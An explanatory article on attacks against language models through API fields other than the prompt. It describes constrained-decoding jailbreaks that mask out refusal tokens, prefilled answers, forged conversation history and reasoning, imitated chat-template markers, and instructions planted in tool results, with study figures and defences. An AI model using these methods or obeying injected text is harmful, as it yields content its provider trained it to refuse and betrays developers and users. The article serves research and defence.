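# Attacks on AI models through APIs and code: why robustness tests must go beyond prompts

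## The parts of a request to an AI model, and who controls them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most software built on these models reaches them through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests a program can send to a model, including settings that a chat window does not show. For example, a company's weather assistant usually sends requests to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model and returns responses. People can use the same interface to seek output that the provider trained the model to refuse, or information that the provider keeps secret.

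Many tests of a model's robustness reword prompts. The tester disguises a harmful request as role play or writes it in a simple cipher, then counts how often the model complies. An attack that works through the wording of a natural-language prompt is called a content-based attack. But the prompt is only one field of a request to the model, and an attacker can write in the other fields too. A test that varies only the wording of prompts doesn't measure attacks made through those fields.

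### A weather request, field by field

Suppose a traveller types "What is the weather in Tokyo?" into an assistant on a travel site. The site's program puts that sentence into a larger request. The fields in the table follow *Create a model response*, OpenAI's reference page for text-generation requests. The weather function comes from a worked example by OpenAI (2025) for developers who run its gpt-oss models on their own machines.

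| Part of the request | In the weather assistant | Who normally supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | "Use a friendly tone." | The site's developer |
| Earlier turns | A question about Osaka and the assistant's answer | The site's program, from its own records |
| User message | "What is the weather in Tokyo?" | The traveller |
| Function definitions | A function that takes a city and a unit, Celsius or Fahrenheit | The site's developer |
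| Tool result | Temperature 20, sunny | An outside weather service |
| Output schema | The answer must have a city (text) and a temperature (number) | The site's developer |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, at most 200 tokens | The site's developer |

The request includes a tool result because the model cannot look up the weather. Function calling lets a model return a structured request for outside software to run a tool. The model therefore first responds to the traveller's question with only the function's name and the argument "Tokyo". The site's program queries the weather service, then sends a second request that repeats everything in the first and adds the function call and its result. The model then writes its reply. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields and values that an output or function call must have. Here, it lets the site's program put the reply straight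 into a web page.

An API response contains more than the model's reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* shows a typical response, which includes the text, the reason generation stopped, and the number of input and output tokens. On request, OpenAI also returns the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. Reasoning models produce hidden working before they answer, and a provider can return this as an encrypted reasoning block for the program to send with its next request.

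The table's last column is accurate only for an honest deployment. Anyone with an API account can write every part of the request, including the system instructions, made-up earlier turns and a fake reply from the weather service. A person using a chat window writes only one part and leaves the rest to the provider.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. Each token has a number. In the gpt-oss vocabulary the marker that opens a message is number 200006, which gives some idea of how many there are. At each step the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary: a raw score for that token as the next one. A formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the form that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, give for it, the probability of token *i* is

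p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

where z(i) is the token's logit, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number the caller can set.

Suppose a traveller asks the assistant for the weather in Tokyo on a day in 2090. No forecast exists, so a sensible answer begins with "Sorry". In this simplified example, the other three candidates for the first token are "Sunny", "Rain" and "{", which opens an object in JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs.

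| First token | Logit | Probability, T = 1 | Probability, T = 0.5 | Probability, T = 2 | Log-probability, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 3 | 64.4% | 86.5% | 45.5% | −0.44 |
| Sunny | 2 | 23.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% | −1.44 |
| Rain | 1 | 8.7% | 1.6% | 16.7% | −2.44 |
| { | 0 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% | −3.44 |

At T = 1 the exponentials are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 31.19, and 20.09 divided by 31.19 is 0.644. The server draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. A low temperature raises the probability of the most likely token, and a high one makes the probabilities more even. Another setting, top_p, removes the least likely tokens. At 0.8 it keeps the smallest group of leading tokens that holds at least 80% of the probability, here "Sorry" and "Sunny", and rescales them to 73.1% and 26.9%.

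The last column is the natural logarithm of the T = 1 probabilities, the form in which APIs report them. Consecutive entries differ by exactly 1, as the logits do. Anyone who can read the log-probabilities can therefore work out the logits, up to a constant added to all of them.

The model computes only the logits. Ordinary server code then samples the next token from them, and the caller can partly control how that code runs.

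### One sequence of text, resent every time

When the question about Tokyo arrives, the model has kept nothing of the earlier exchange about Osaka. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's interface works the same way by default, so the program resends the whole conversation every time. Both companies also offer to store the conversation. OpenAI lets a program refer to a previous response by an identifier, and Anthropic has a trial feature that keeps a thread until five minutes after its last request. With storage, the program sends less data, but the model still has to process the earlier text, and OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the chain as input.

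When the program sends the conversation history itself, that history is the caller's account of what was said. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not have come from its model, Claude, and that they can write such messages themselves. OpenAI's reference describes messages in the assistant's role as "presumed to have been generated by the model". Developers may supply assistant messages for ordinary reasons, such as showing the model two or three sample answers in the right style or carrying over a conversation that began with another company's model.

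Before the model runs, software uses a chat template to join the text fields into a single sequence. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, like any other language model of its type. The template adds control tokens that mark where each message starts and whose it is. For the weather assistant on a gpt-oss model, the sequence opens with a system message that holds the date and the level of reasoning effort. Next comes a developer message with the site's instructions and the weather function written as a short piece of code with comments. The earlier turns and the traveller's question follow, and the sequence ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which the model then writes. If a developer leaves that marker out, some models continue the user's message instead of replying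 to it.

These markers are conventions that a model learns in training. Hugging Face gives the example of two models that use different markers despite being descended from the same Mistral base model. The ranking of the speakers also seems to be learned in training. OpenAI gives gpt-oss an order of precedence for conflicting instructions: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The template does not enforce this order, so a model ranks an instruction inside a weather report last only to the extent that training taught it to.

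Zhang and colleagues use two terms from computer networking to divide all this. The data plane is the prompt and the response, and the control plane is the set of formatting rules that limits what the model can write. Temperature and top_p belong with the formatting rules because they also act on the probabilities and need not appear in the text. In this wider sense, the data plane is the text a model reads and writes, and the control plane is the settings and rules that govern how it generates that text.

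An output schema can be both part of the prompt and a constraint on sampling. OpenAI's guide for gpt-oss has developers put the schema in the developer message, where the model reads it like any other text, but warns that this only influences the output. To guarantee the format, the developer must also enforce the schema during sampling. This is usually done through constrained decoding, in which the server gives zero probability at each step to every token that would break the format.

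### How models refuse, and where the filters sit

Providers train their models to refuse some requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI traditionally trained ChatGPT to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse outright. They found this approach brittle when a prompt obscures its intent, and proposed training on the safety of the answer instead, which OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. Both methods teach the model which sentences to write.

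A model's refusals can nearly all begin with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two open models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. When they started the answers of the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

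They also compared the trained models with their base versions token by token on harmful answers, and found that the probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. They attribute this to the training data. Human writers do not naturally compose examples in which an assistant starts to help with something harmful and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded or penalised for answers it has generated itself, so one that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the bad opening from which it could learn to recover. The percentages come from small models from 2023 and 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones. The dependence of refusals on particular words is more general. In the four-token example, the assistant can decline to forecast the weather in 2090 only if it can write "Sorry".

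Besides training the model, providers use guardrails, which are filters or classifiers outside the model that check inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three ways a request can fail. A validation check may reject the input with an error code. A classifier that monitors the answer as it streams may cut it off and mark the response as a refusal. Or the model may decline in ordinary sentences, which software cannot distinguish from any other reply without reading the text. The API returns a classifier's refusal as a successful response, so a tester who looks only for errors will miss it.

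It is hard to tell from outside how much each layer contributes. Zhang and colleagues sent GPT-4o the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, a standard test set, as plain prompts. Six answers (a reported 1.1%) contained harmful content. They attribute another 25 answers, which were longer refusals, to the model's training, and the rest, about 94%, which were short stock refusals, to an external guardrail. They had no access to OpenAI's servers and inferred this split from the form of the answers, but if they are right, the test mostly measured the guardrail.

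### Three kinds of attacker

The easiest attacker to picture is an API customer who wants forbidden output, or secrets such as the hidden instructions of someone else's product or the numbers that make up the model. This customer has an account, pays for requests and controls every part of the request listed in the table. The provider has to defend itself against this customer.

An outsider may have no account, and attacks by planting material where a victim's system will read it, such as in a web page, an email, a comment in a code project or a tampered weather feed. The feed might return "sunny, 20 degrees" followed by an instruction for the assistant to recommend a certain umbrella shop. The victims are the traveller and the site's developer, who have both behaved honestly.

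A co-tenant is another customer whose requests run on the same servers as the victim's. A co-tenant can attack without supplying any text that the victim's model reads. Customers on the same machine share its queues and memory, and providers keep some computation for reuse. OpenAI's caching options, for instance, hold the processed beginning of a prompt for 30 minutes by default. One customer's traffic can therefore affect another's or reveal information about it.

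Jailbreaks and prompt injections fall on different sides of these distinctions, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak is an attack that makes a model produce what it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. In a prompt injection, a model treats untrusted text as instructions. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complained about the confusion in a 5 March blog post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). His test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is that an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. The term "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command.

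By this test, a customer who invents a whole conversation to get forbidden output is jailbreaking. The umbrella advertisement is an injection, even though it contains no request that a model would refuse on safety grounds. These terms have no settled usage. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used security catalogues, OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, both list jailbreaking under prompt injection. A product sold as protection against "prompt injection" may therefore cover either attack or both.

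### What an attack success rate covers

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge is often another language model, such as GPT-4 in the tests by Qi and colleagues. They used the term "attack success rate" only for tests that included an attack, and called the same ratio the "harmfulness rate" in tests without one.

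The attack success rate varies greatly with the choice of test. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse by showing it written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful. Using the same judge for both tests, they found an attack success rate of 6.7% on 420 prompts from the StrongREJECT set and 45.3% on 2,000 from WildJailbreak. The model also refused 42.8% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, a problem that attack success rates don't measure.

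Both sets of attacks relied on the wording of the prompt. The StrongREJECT prompts came in seven styles, including a plain request, role play, text with the vowels removed and a letter-substitution cipher. All seven belong in the user-message row of the table. A low score on such a test is evidence about that row, but it gives no direct evidence about a forged history, a hostile tool result or an output schema written by the attacker.

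In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) observed that security studies of language models tended to assume an attacker who either holds the model's weights or can only send and read text. Real APIs gave a level of access between these two, which they called "gray-box" access. In December 2023 they attacked three features that OpenAI had recently added around GPT-4: fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a customer's examples), function calling and document retrieval. They found weaknesses in all three and concluded that any addition to what an API exposes can create new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's request format has since gained fields for encrypted reasoning, stored conversations and explicit control of the prompt cache.

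## Output formats that leave the model no way to refuse

When a server enforces an output schema, such as the one in the weather request, it limits which tokens the model can write. This can exclude the tokens the model would need to write a refusal. Two studies from 2026 used this limit to get harmful answers from models that often refuse the same requests.

### From a schema to a mask

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time in OpenAI's own test. Training alone did not satisfy developers, because a program that reads thousands of replies a day would still fail on the other 7%. OpenAI therefore added constrained decoding, which raised the figure to 100%.

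The server first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define which texts are valid. OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, which can describe brackets nested inside brackets. Before each token, the server checks the text so far against the grammar to find which tokens could come next and still allow a valid ending. It masks every other token by setting its logit to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. The server then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, samples a token, and repeats the check with the longer text.

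OpenAI's example is a schema whose only field is a number called "value". The answer can begin with an opening brace, or with a token that combines the brace and a quotation mark. Once the model has written the brace and the first letters of "value", another opening brace is no longer valid. The set of permitted tokens keeps changing throughout the answer.

Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, give the rescaling as a formula. In simplified notation it is

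P_G(y) = P(y) · [y ∈ V_G] / Σ P(v), summed over all v in V_G

where P(y) is the model's probability for token y given the prompt and the text so far, and V_G is the set of tokens that the grammar G permits at that point. The square bracket equals 1 if y is in the set and 0 if it is not.

Suppose the traveller asks again for the weather in Tokyo in 2090, and this time the model is almost certain to decline.

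| First token | Model's probability | Permitted by the schema | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.97 | No | 0 |
| { | 0.02 | Yes | 0.02 / 0.03 = 0.67 |
| {" | 0.01 | Yes | 0.01 / 0.03 = 0.33 |

The model opens a JSON object and reaches the temperature field. The schema allows only a number there, so the model writes one, and the traveller sees an invented forecast. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, warns that a model given input unrelated to the schema will still try to fill in the fields and may make up their contents.

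The 0.97 probability of "Sorry" has no effect on the last column, which depends only on the ratio between the permitted tokens' probabilities. If the model had given "Sorry" 0.9997 and the other two tokens 0.0002 and 0.0001, the masked probabilities would still be 0.67 and 0.33. Training the model to refuse more firmly therefore makes no difference at this step unless it also changes that ratio.

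Output formats can also reduce accuracy on harmless tasks, but researchers disagree about whether the main cause is enforcing the format or asking for it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing a grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, while asking for JSON without enforcing it had a small and inconsistent effect. *The Format Tax* (2026) attributes most of the loss on open-weight models to the request for a format in the prompt, and reports that recent closed models seem to have overcome the problem.

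### Why refusal training stops working

Zhang, Lu and Li describe the safety problem in terms of two sets. Training teaches a model to put nearly all its probability on a set R of refusals, such as "I cannot assist with that". A grammar defines a set L(G) of permitted outputs. If G is the grammar of Python, that sentence is not a valid program. The two sets do not overlap,

R ∩ L(G) = ∅

and the probability of a refusal is zero. The model has to choose among programs, and its safety training contained few examples of how to choose safely there.

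In practice the overlap is not quite empty. A Python program can contain a comment in plain English, and a text field in a JSON object can hold the word "Sorry". But Qi and colleagues found that refusals nearly always start with the same few words, and those words cannot come first here. An attacker who writes the schema also decides what the model must write before it reaches any free text. (A caller can steer the same opening tokens by prefilling the answer, where an API allows it.)

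### Schemas written by an attacker

Zhang and colleagues, a separate group from Zhang, Lu and Li, named this technique the Constrained Decoding Attack and presented it at the security conference CCS in November 2026. The prompt is harmless, but the mask makes the model write text the attacker has chosen. Where the schema allows free text again, the model tends to continue from the attacker's text.

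The attack has two versions, EnumAttack and DictAttack. EnumAttack places the whole harmful request in the schema as a value that the model must write. DictAttack splits the request between the prompt (the data plane) and the schema (the control plane) so that neither looks harmful by itself, and the model combines the parts as it answers.

They tested 13 models on five standard sets of harmful requests. Without a guardrail on the schema, DictAttack's average success rate over the five sets was 94.3% on GPT-5, 94.7% on gpt-oss-120b, 97.5% on DeepSeek-R1 and 99.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The baseline they emphasise is the 1.1% success rate of direct AdvBench requests to GPT-4o. This exaggerates the contrast, because it comes from a different model and from the set on which direct requests to GPT-4o succeeded least often. Such requests succeeded 26.0% of the time on HarmBench and 33.9% on SorryBench.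 DictAttack succeeded against GPT-4o on at least 98.4% of the requests in every set, so the effect is very large even when the model and requests are the same.

On Llama-3.1-8B, EnumAttack worked about equally well with two different serving programs and two different grammar engines, so the weakness does not seem to be a bug in one product.

GPT-4o judged the answers. It was supposed to count an attack as successful only if the answer contained specific harmful content, which is stricter than counting every answer that isn't a refusal. In the GPT-4o results, the model judged its own answers, which is a reason to distrust the exact percentages. But it would have had to misjudge an implausible number of answers to produce the jump from 34% to 98%.

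### Auditing the schema

Running a guardrail over the schema as well as the prompt can block most EnumAttack attempts. Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, reduced EnumAttack's average success rate on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 95.8% to 7.9%, because the harmful request is readable in the schema. The same classifier detected only 1.7% of DictAttack attempts.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o check the prompt and schema together. It detected 24.2% of DictAttack attempts on AdvBench, leaving the 75.8% success rate they report for a guarded GPT-4o. When they sent the two parts in separate requests, detection fell to 5.3% because the guardrail examined one request at a time. They consider it impractical to audit the whole conversation at every turn, because the guardrail would need to handle as much text as the model it protects.

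The 75.8% figure comes from one target, one set of requests and one auditor. A more capable auditor might recognise more of the split requests, but more capable target models are also better at reassembling them. DictAttack succeeded only 24% of the time on an undefended Llama-3-8B, apparently because a model that small often failed to reconstruct the request.

An auditor may also have a lot to read, because OpenAI allows up to 120,000 characters of names and fixed values in one schema, roughly 20,000 words of English. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the equivalent guide for Claude, lists limits on optional fields and on fields that accept several types. Anthropic set these limits to keep grammars from taking too long to compile, and they do not restrict what the text says.

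Training can partly protect a model where auditing fails. Zhang and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers, a method that trains a model to divert its internal processing when harmful content starts to form. On 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-3-8B, it cut EnumAttack's success rate from 84% to 32%, and that of AutoDAN-Turbo, a strong attack that uses only the prompt, from 82% to 6%. The two attacks combined still succeeded 78% of the time. The grammar also masks the token that ends an answer until the structure is complete, so the model can't stop before then.

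### When the grammar contains nothing suspicious

Schema auditing can detect an attack only if the schema contains something suspicious. Zhang, Lu and Li's CodeSpear attack avoids this by using the ordinary grammar of a programming language. The harmful coding request stays undisguised in the prompt, and the only change is that the answer must be valid code.

The study tested ten models on 182 requests from RMCBench and 320 from MalwareBench. Its other two benchmarks measure ordinary programming skill. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, decided whether each answer was harmful and, separately, whether the code did what was requested.

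| Models | Judge's criterion | No grammar | Python grammar | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five run locally | Harmful answer | 54.9% | 81.8% | 26.9 |
| Five run locally | Code does what the request asked | 36.6% | 54.6% | 18.0 |
| Five on commercial APIs | Harmful answer | 22.0% | 67.4% | 45.4 |
| Five on commercial APIs | Code does what the request asked | 11.0% | 36.6% | 25.6 |

The share of harmful answers rose more for the commercial models because they started from a lower rate. On RMCBench, it rose from 20.3% to 85.5% for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 32.1% to 55.5% for GPT-5, but only from 60.3% to 63.4% for Llama-3-8B. Grammars for C++ and Java also raised the rate on the two models that the researchers tried them on.

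People who checked 100 of the answers agreed with the AI judge 87% of the time on harm and 85% on function. With that much disagreement, the three-point change for Llama-3-8B means little, but the change for MiniMax-M2.7 is far too large for disagreement to explain. The choice of criterion also greatly affects how serious the danger appears. On the commercial models, the number of answers that did what the request asked was only about half the number judged harmful.

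Zhang, Lu and Li left input filters out of the defences they considered, arguing that someone who runs a model locally can switch them off and that on a commercial service they slow down responses. The omission matters more for CodeSpear than for DictAttack, because CodeSpear's prompt states the harmful request openly. An input classifier would be as likely to catch it as any other direct request. The commercial APIs may have had their own filters during the tests, but the researchers could not see them.

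GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini avoided many of the requests by answering with "pass", a Python statement that does nothing. It was the only safe answer the grammar allowed. When the researchers excluded it from the grammar, the mask blocked it just as it blocks "Sorry", and GPT-5's rate of harmful answers on RMCBench rose from 55.5% to 70.3%.

### CodeShield and its cost

CodeShield, the repair that Zhang, Lu and Li propose, trains a model to prefer three kinds of answer in this order:

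refusal in words > harmless code > harmful code

The model refuses when it can write anything, but if a grammar rules out refusals, it writes harmless code, its second preference.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. For each pair it minimises

−log σ(s(better) − s(worse)), where s(y) = β log(P_new(y) / P_old(y))

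Here P_old and P_new are the probabilities of an answer before and during training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Ordinary safety training with DPO pairs refusals with harmful answers. CodeShield pairs refusals with harmless code, and harmless code with harmful code. The last pairing acts directly on the ratio that masking preserves.

The harmless code has to vary, or an attacker could exclude it from the grammar, as the researchers excluded "pass". So for each of 2,000 malicious requests, they drew five random, unrelated programs from a large public collection. An attacker would have to forbid loops, functions and other structures to exclude such varied code, and harmful programs need those structures too.

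The researchers compared CodeShield with a version trained the same way but without the harmless code. The harmful-answer rates in this table are averages over RMCBench and MalwareBench with the Python grammar enforced. The coding score is the share of ordinary programming tasks solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, refusal training only | Harmful, CodeShield | Coding score, original | Coding score, CodeShield |
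|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% | 68.6% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% | 53.7% | 46.9% |

The first row is the best evidence for the two-set explanation. Refusal training cut Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's harmful answers in ordinary use from 28.4% to 5.4%, but almost none of that improvement remained when the grammar was applied. The other two models kept some of the improvement under the grammar, presumably because refusal training also lowers the probability of harmful code.

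Zhang, Lu and Li call the loss of coding ability acceptable, but Llama-3-8B lost almost seven points, which many developers would notice. They also mixed 40,000 ordinary coding tasks into the training to protect performance, which may be why Qwen2.5-7B improved. The coding benchmarks contain routine exercises, so they don't measure how often CodeShield wrongly triggers on legitimate security work. Such errors could be hard to spot because, with the grammar enforced, the developer would receive valid code for some unrelated task and no refusal message.

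The researchers also tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it. Another AI model revised the grammar for up to ten rounds, trying to exclude the harmless code it saw. The rate of harmful answers rose in four of six combinations of model and benchmark, by about five percentage points at most, and never exceeded 12.6%. That is a good result, but the test counted only the answer from the final round, and a real attacker would keep any harmful program produced in an earlier one. All three models tested are also small, at 7 or 8 billion parameters.

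### Schemas that weaken refusals without a mask

A schema can make refusals less likely even when the server masks no tokens. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the function definitions that developers give to AI agents, usually as JSON schemas. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of a set of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% of them as an agent with tools.

To find out why, Pan and colleagues computed a score from the model's internal activity that normally separates harmful from harmless requests. They measured how well it did so on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.927 in the chatbot setting and 0.740 with the agent's instructions and tools added. It recovered to 0.885 when they rewrote the same function definitions as plain text, but was only 0.776 when they kept the JSON layout and replaced the words with nonsense.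 The layout therefore seems to matter more than what the tools do. They suggest that models learn in training to associate this layout with taking action.

Their fix, SafeKeep, has the model judge each request with the tools described in plain text, and passes on the original schemas only if the request seems safe. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. It reached 45.0% when the models made the same judgement with the JSON schemas in view, so the extra check accounts for part of the gain and the plain text for the rest. The exception was GPT-5.4-mini, which refused more harmful requests when it judged them from the schemas, but handled harmful and harmless requests less accurately overall.

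The JSON format itself may explain part of the Constrained Decoding Attack's success. In a small case study of Phi-3.5-MoE, Zhang and colleagues found that switching to a JSON format roughly halved the probability of a refusal before the schema forced any harmful text. Their main results combine the effects of the format, the forced text and the disguised request. CodeSpear isolates the effect of the token mask better because it uses the same prompt with and without the grammar.

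### Refusals and filters outside the grammar

Zhang and colleagues suggest that servers should never mask certain refusal tokens. In the toy case, adding "Sorry" to the permitted set restores its probability to 0.97. The developer's program must then handle answers that do not fit the schema, but providers already ask developers to do this. OpenAI has returned refusals in a separate field since it launched structured outputs in August 2024. Anthropic states that a refusal takes precedence over the schema. It also states that the grammar does not apply to Claude's thinking, so the model can consider a request in free text before it answers.

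These provisions are not enough by themselves. Both of Zhang and colleagues' attacks succeeded almost every time on the GPT-4o version that OpenAI launched with the separate refusal field. OpenAI does not explain when during an answer the model can switch to a refusal. If it can do so only at the start, it would not refuse a request that becomes recognisable as harmful later in the answer. Letting a model reason before it answers does not guarantee a refusal either, since GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both do this.

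A filter on the output might catch what the earlier checks miss, because a harmful answer has to contain something harmful however the request reaches the model. Neither study measured a separate output filter. Zhang and colleagues argue against relying on one for two reasons. It adds cost and delay, and an attacker can make the answer look like a legitimate safety audit that quotes harmful material, so the filter would have to block real audits or let the attack through. The second objection applies to a filter that sees only the finished text. As they point out, a server could record which tokens the schema forced and which the model chose, and a filter could use that record.

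Some providers check model output. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* describes streaming classifiers that cover Claude 4 and later models, and according to OpenAI's guide, developers should expect that a content filter may cut answers short. The attacks got past any such filter that was running on a commercial API during the tests, but the tests do not show whether they would get past filters added since then.

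Some of the models tested are also no longer the newest. OpenAI now recommends GPT-5.6 for new projects, and Google already had a preview of Gemini 3 available when Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had reported the weakness to both companies in early 2025, before the release of GPT-5, and could not see what either company changed in response. The results for open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss remain current for as long as people run those versions, because developers cannot withdraw downloaded copies.

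Neither study included Claude. Zhang and colleagues explain that Anthropic's public API did not offer constrained decoding with a JSON schema. Anthropic has since introduced it, first as a public beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, with a version label dated 13 November 2025. It is now a standard feature on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

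## Conversation history and tool results written by the attacker

An output schema can prevent a model from writing a refusal. A caller can also write some of the model's earlier turns, so that the model continues from text it never generated. This requires no special access, because the caller's program sends the whole conversation with every request.

### Why a model continues from words it did not write

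For a request x, the probability of an answer made up of tokens y1 to yn is a product with one factor for each token:

P(y1 … yn | x) = P(y1 | x) · P(y2 | x, y1) · … · P(yn | x, y1 … yn−1)

Prefill is text that the caller supplies as the start of the model's answer. If the prefill is k tokens long, the model starts sampling at token k + 1 and computes that token's probability from everything before it, including the prefill. The model has no separate record of which tokens it generated, so the supplied tokens affect the next one exactly as they would if the model had generated them.

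Suppose the traveller asks again about Tokyo in 2090, and the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.97 as the first token. The caller prefills the answer with "On that day Tokyo will be", so the first token is already filled and the 0.97 no longer applies. The most likely next word is now something like "sunny", because sentences that begin this way usually describe the weather.

A prefill replaces the first few tokens of the model's response, where Qi and colleagues found most of the effect of safety training. It is weaker than a grammar mask because it fixes only the opening, so the model can still write "In fact, nobody can forecast that" in its second sentence.

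Anthropic used to recommend prefilling to developers for skipping preambles, producing JSON and keeping a character consistent in role play. Attackers also use it to jailbreak models, and *Prefill-level Jailbreak* (2025) reported success rates of up to 99.82% on certain models.

### Four places to write

| Place | Harmless example | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | "On that day Tokyo will be" | An API customer, if the provider accepts prefills |
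| Exposed reasoning | "A forecast for 2090 is a fair request, so I will give one." | An API customer, if the provider lets callers edit the reasoning |
| Earlier turns | An invented reply in which the assistant forecast Osaka's weather for 2090 | An API customer |
| Tool result | An invented weather report for Tokyo in 2090 | An API customer, or an outsider who controls the weather feed |

Conversation turns and tool results written by an attacker change what a normal next answer looks like. If the history shows the assistant forecasting Osaka's weather for 2090, the model is more likely to do the same for Tokyo. The model still begins a new answer after these messages, so it can start with "Sorry" and refuse. A prefilled answer can constrain the model more by breaking off mid-sentence, which leaves few natural ways to continue.

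In 2023, Pelrine and colleagues found weaknesses in function calling that exposed developers of applications built on GPT-4 to attacks by their users. A user could get the assistant to reveal the definitions of the developer's functions, and then to call those functions with arguments the user had chosen. In the more recent attacks on function calling described below, the attacker is the API customer and also writes the function definitions.

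### Role markers hidden in ordinary text

An attacker who can write in only one field may try to forge the others. If they type a chat template marker into a user message or a web page, poorly written software may convert the text into the real control token. The model then receives what looks like the start of a new message, perhaps from the assistant or the system.

*Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) summarises two attacks that exploit chat templates. In ChatBug, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the template's fixed structure to supply the start of the model's answer. They compared a stock phrase, a phrase adapted to the request and an opening written by a model without safety training, and the last worked best. In ChatInject, Chang, Jun and Lee (2026) imitated the template inside user input to plant forged assistant replies, and also tried forged reasoning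 markers. They targeted AI agents, which read a lot of text from outside. In the weather example, the tampered feed could follow "sunny, 20 degrees" with an invented exchange in which the assistant has already recommended the umbrella shop.

A server can clean its input by deleting any text that matches a marker, or by converting untrusted text to tokens with control-token recognition switched off. With the second method, gpt-oss's opening marker becomes a few ordinary tokens for punctuation and letters instead of token 200006. The second method is safer because it doesn't depend on a list of forbidden strings.

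Neither method is a complete defence. Models identify who is speaking from patterns in text, so an imitation marker spelled out in ordinary tokens may still have some effect. Cleaning also fails when a caller puts a forged reply in the API's assistant field, because the template adds genuine markers around it.

### A controlled test of prefilled reasoning

Most large providers hide or encrypt their models' reasoning, but DeepSeek's API has an editable field for it. A model that reasons first might recover from a bad opening before it answers, but an attacker might write the reasoning as well. Brůna and colleagues tested both possibilities in a study published in September 2026.

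The experiment combined three kinds of prefix with two reasoning conditions. The prefix was either absent, static (one stock phrase of agreement, broken off mid-sentence) or contextual (an opening that named the specific request). The reasoning was either unchanged or replaced with a harmful plan that a model without safety training had written for that request. Each plan ended with the same sentence announcing a helpful answer. With 100 AdvBench requests and three models, this made 3 × 2 × 100 × 3 = 1,800 cases.

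The table gives the share of answers that the judge rated as fully harmful.

| Prefix | Reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untouched | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Static | Untouched | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Contextual | Untouched | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| None | Injected | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Static | Injected | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Contextual | Injected | 97% | 76% | 0% |

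Injected reasoning had no effect by itself. With a prefix, it added 14 to 46 percentage points on the two vulnerable models. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never gave a fully harmful answer, but in 8% of cases with injected reasoning and a static prefix, it wrote more than one harmful sentence before stopping.

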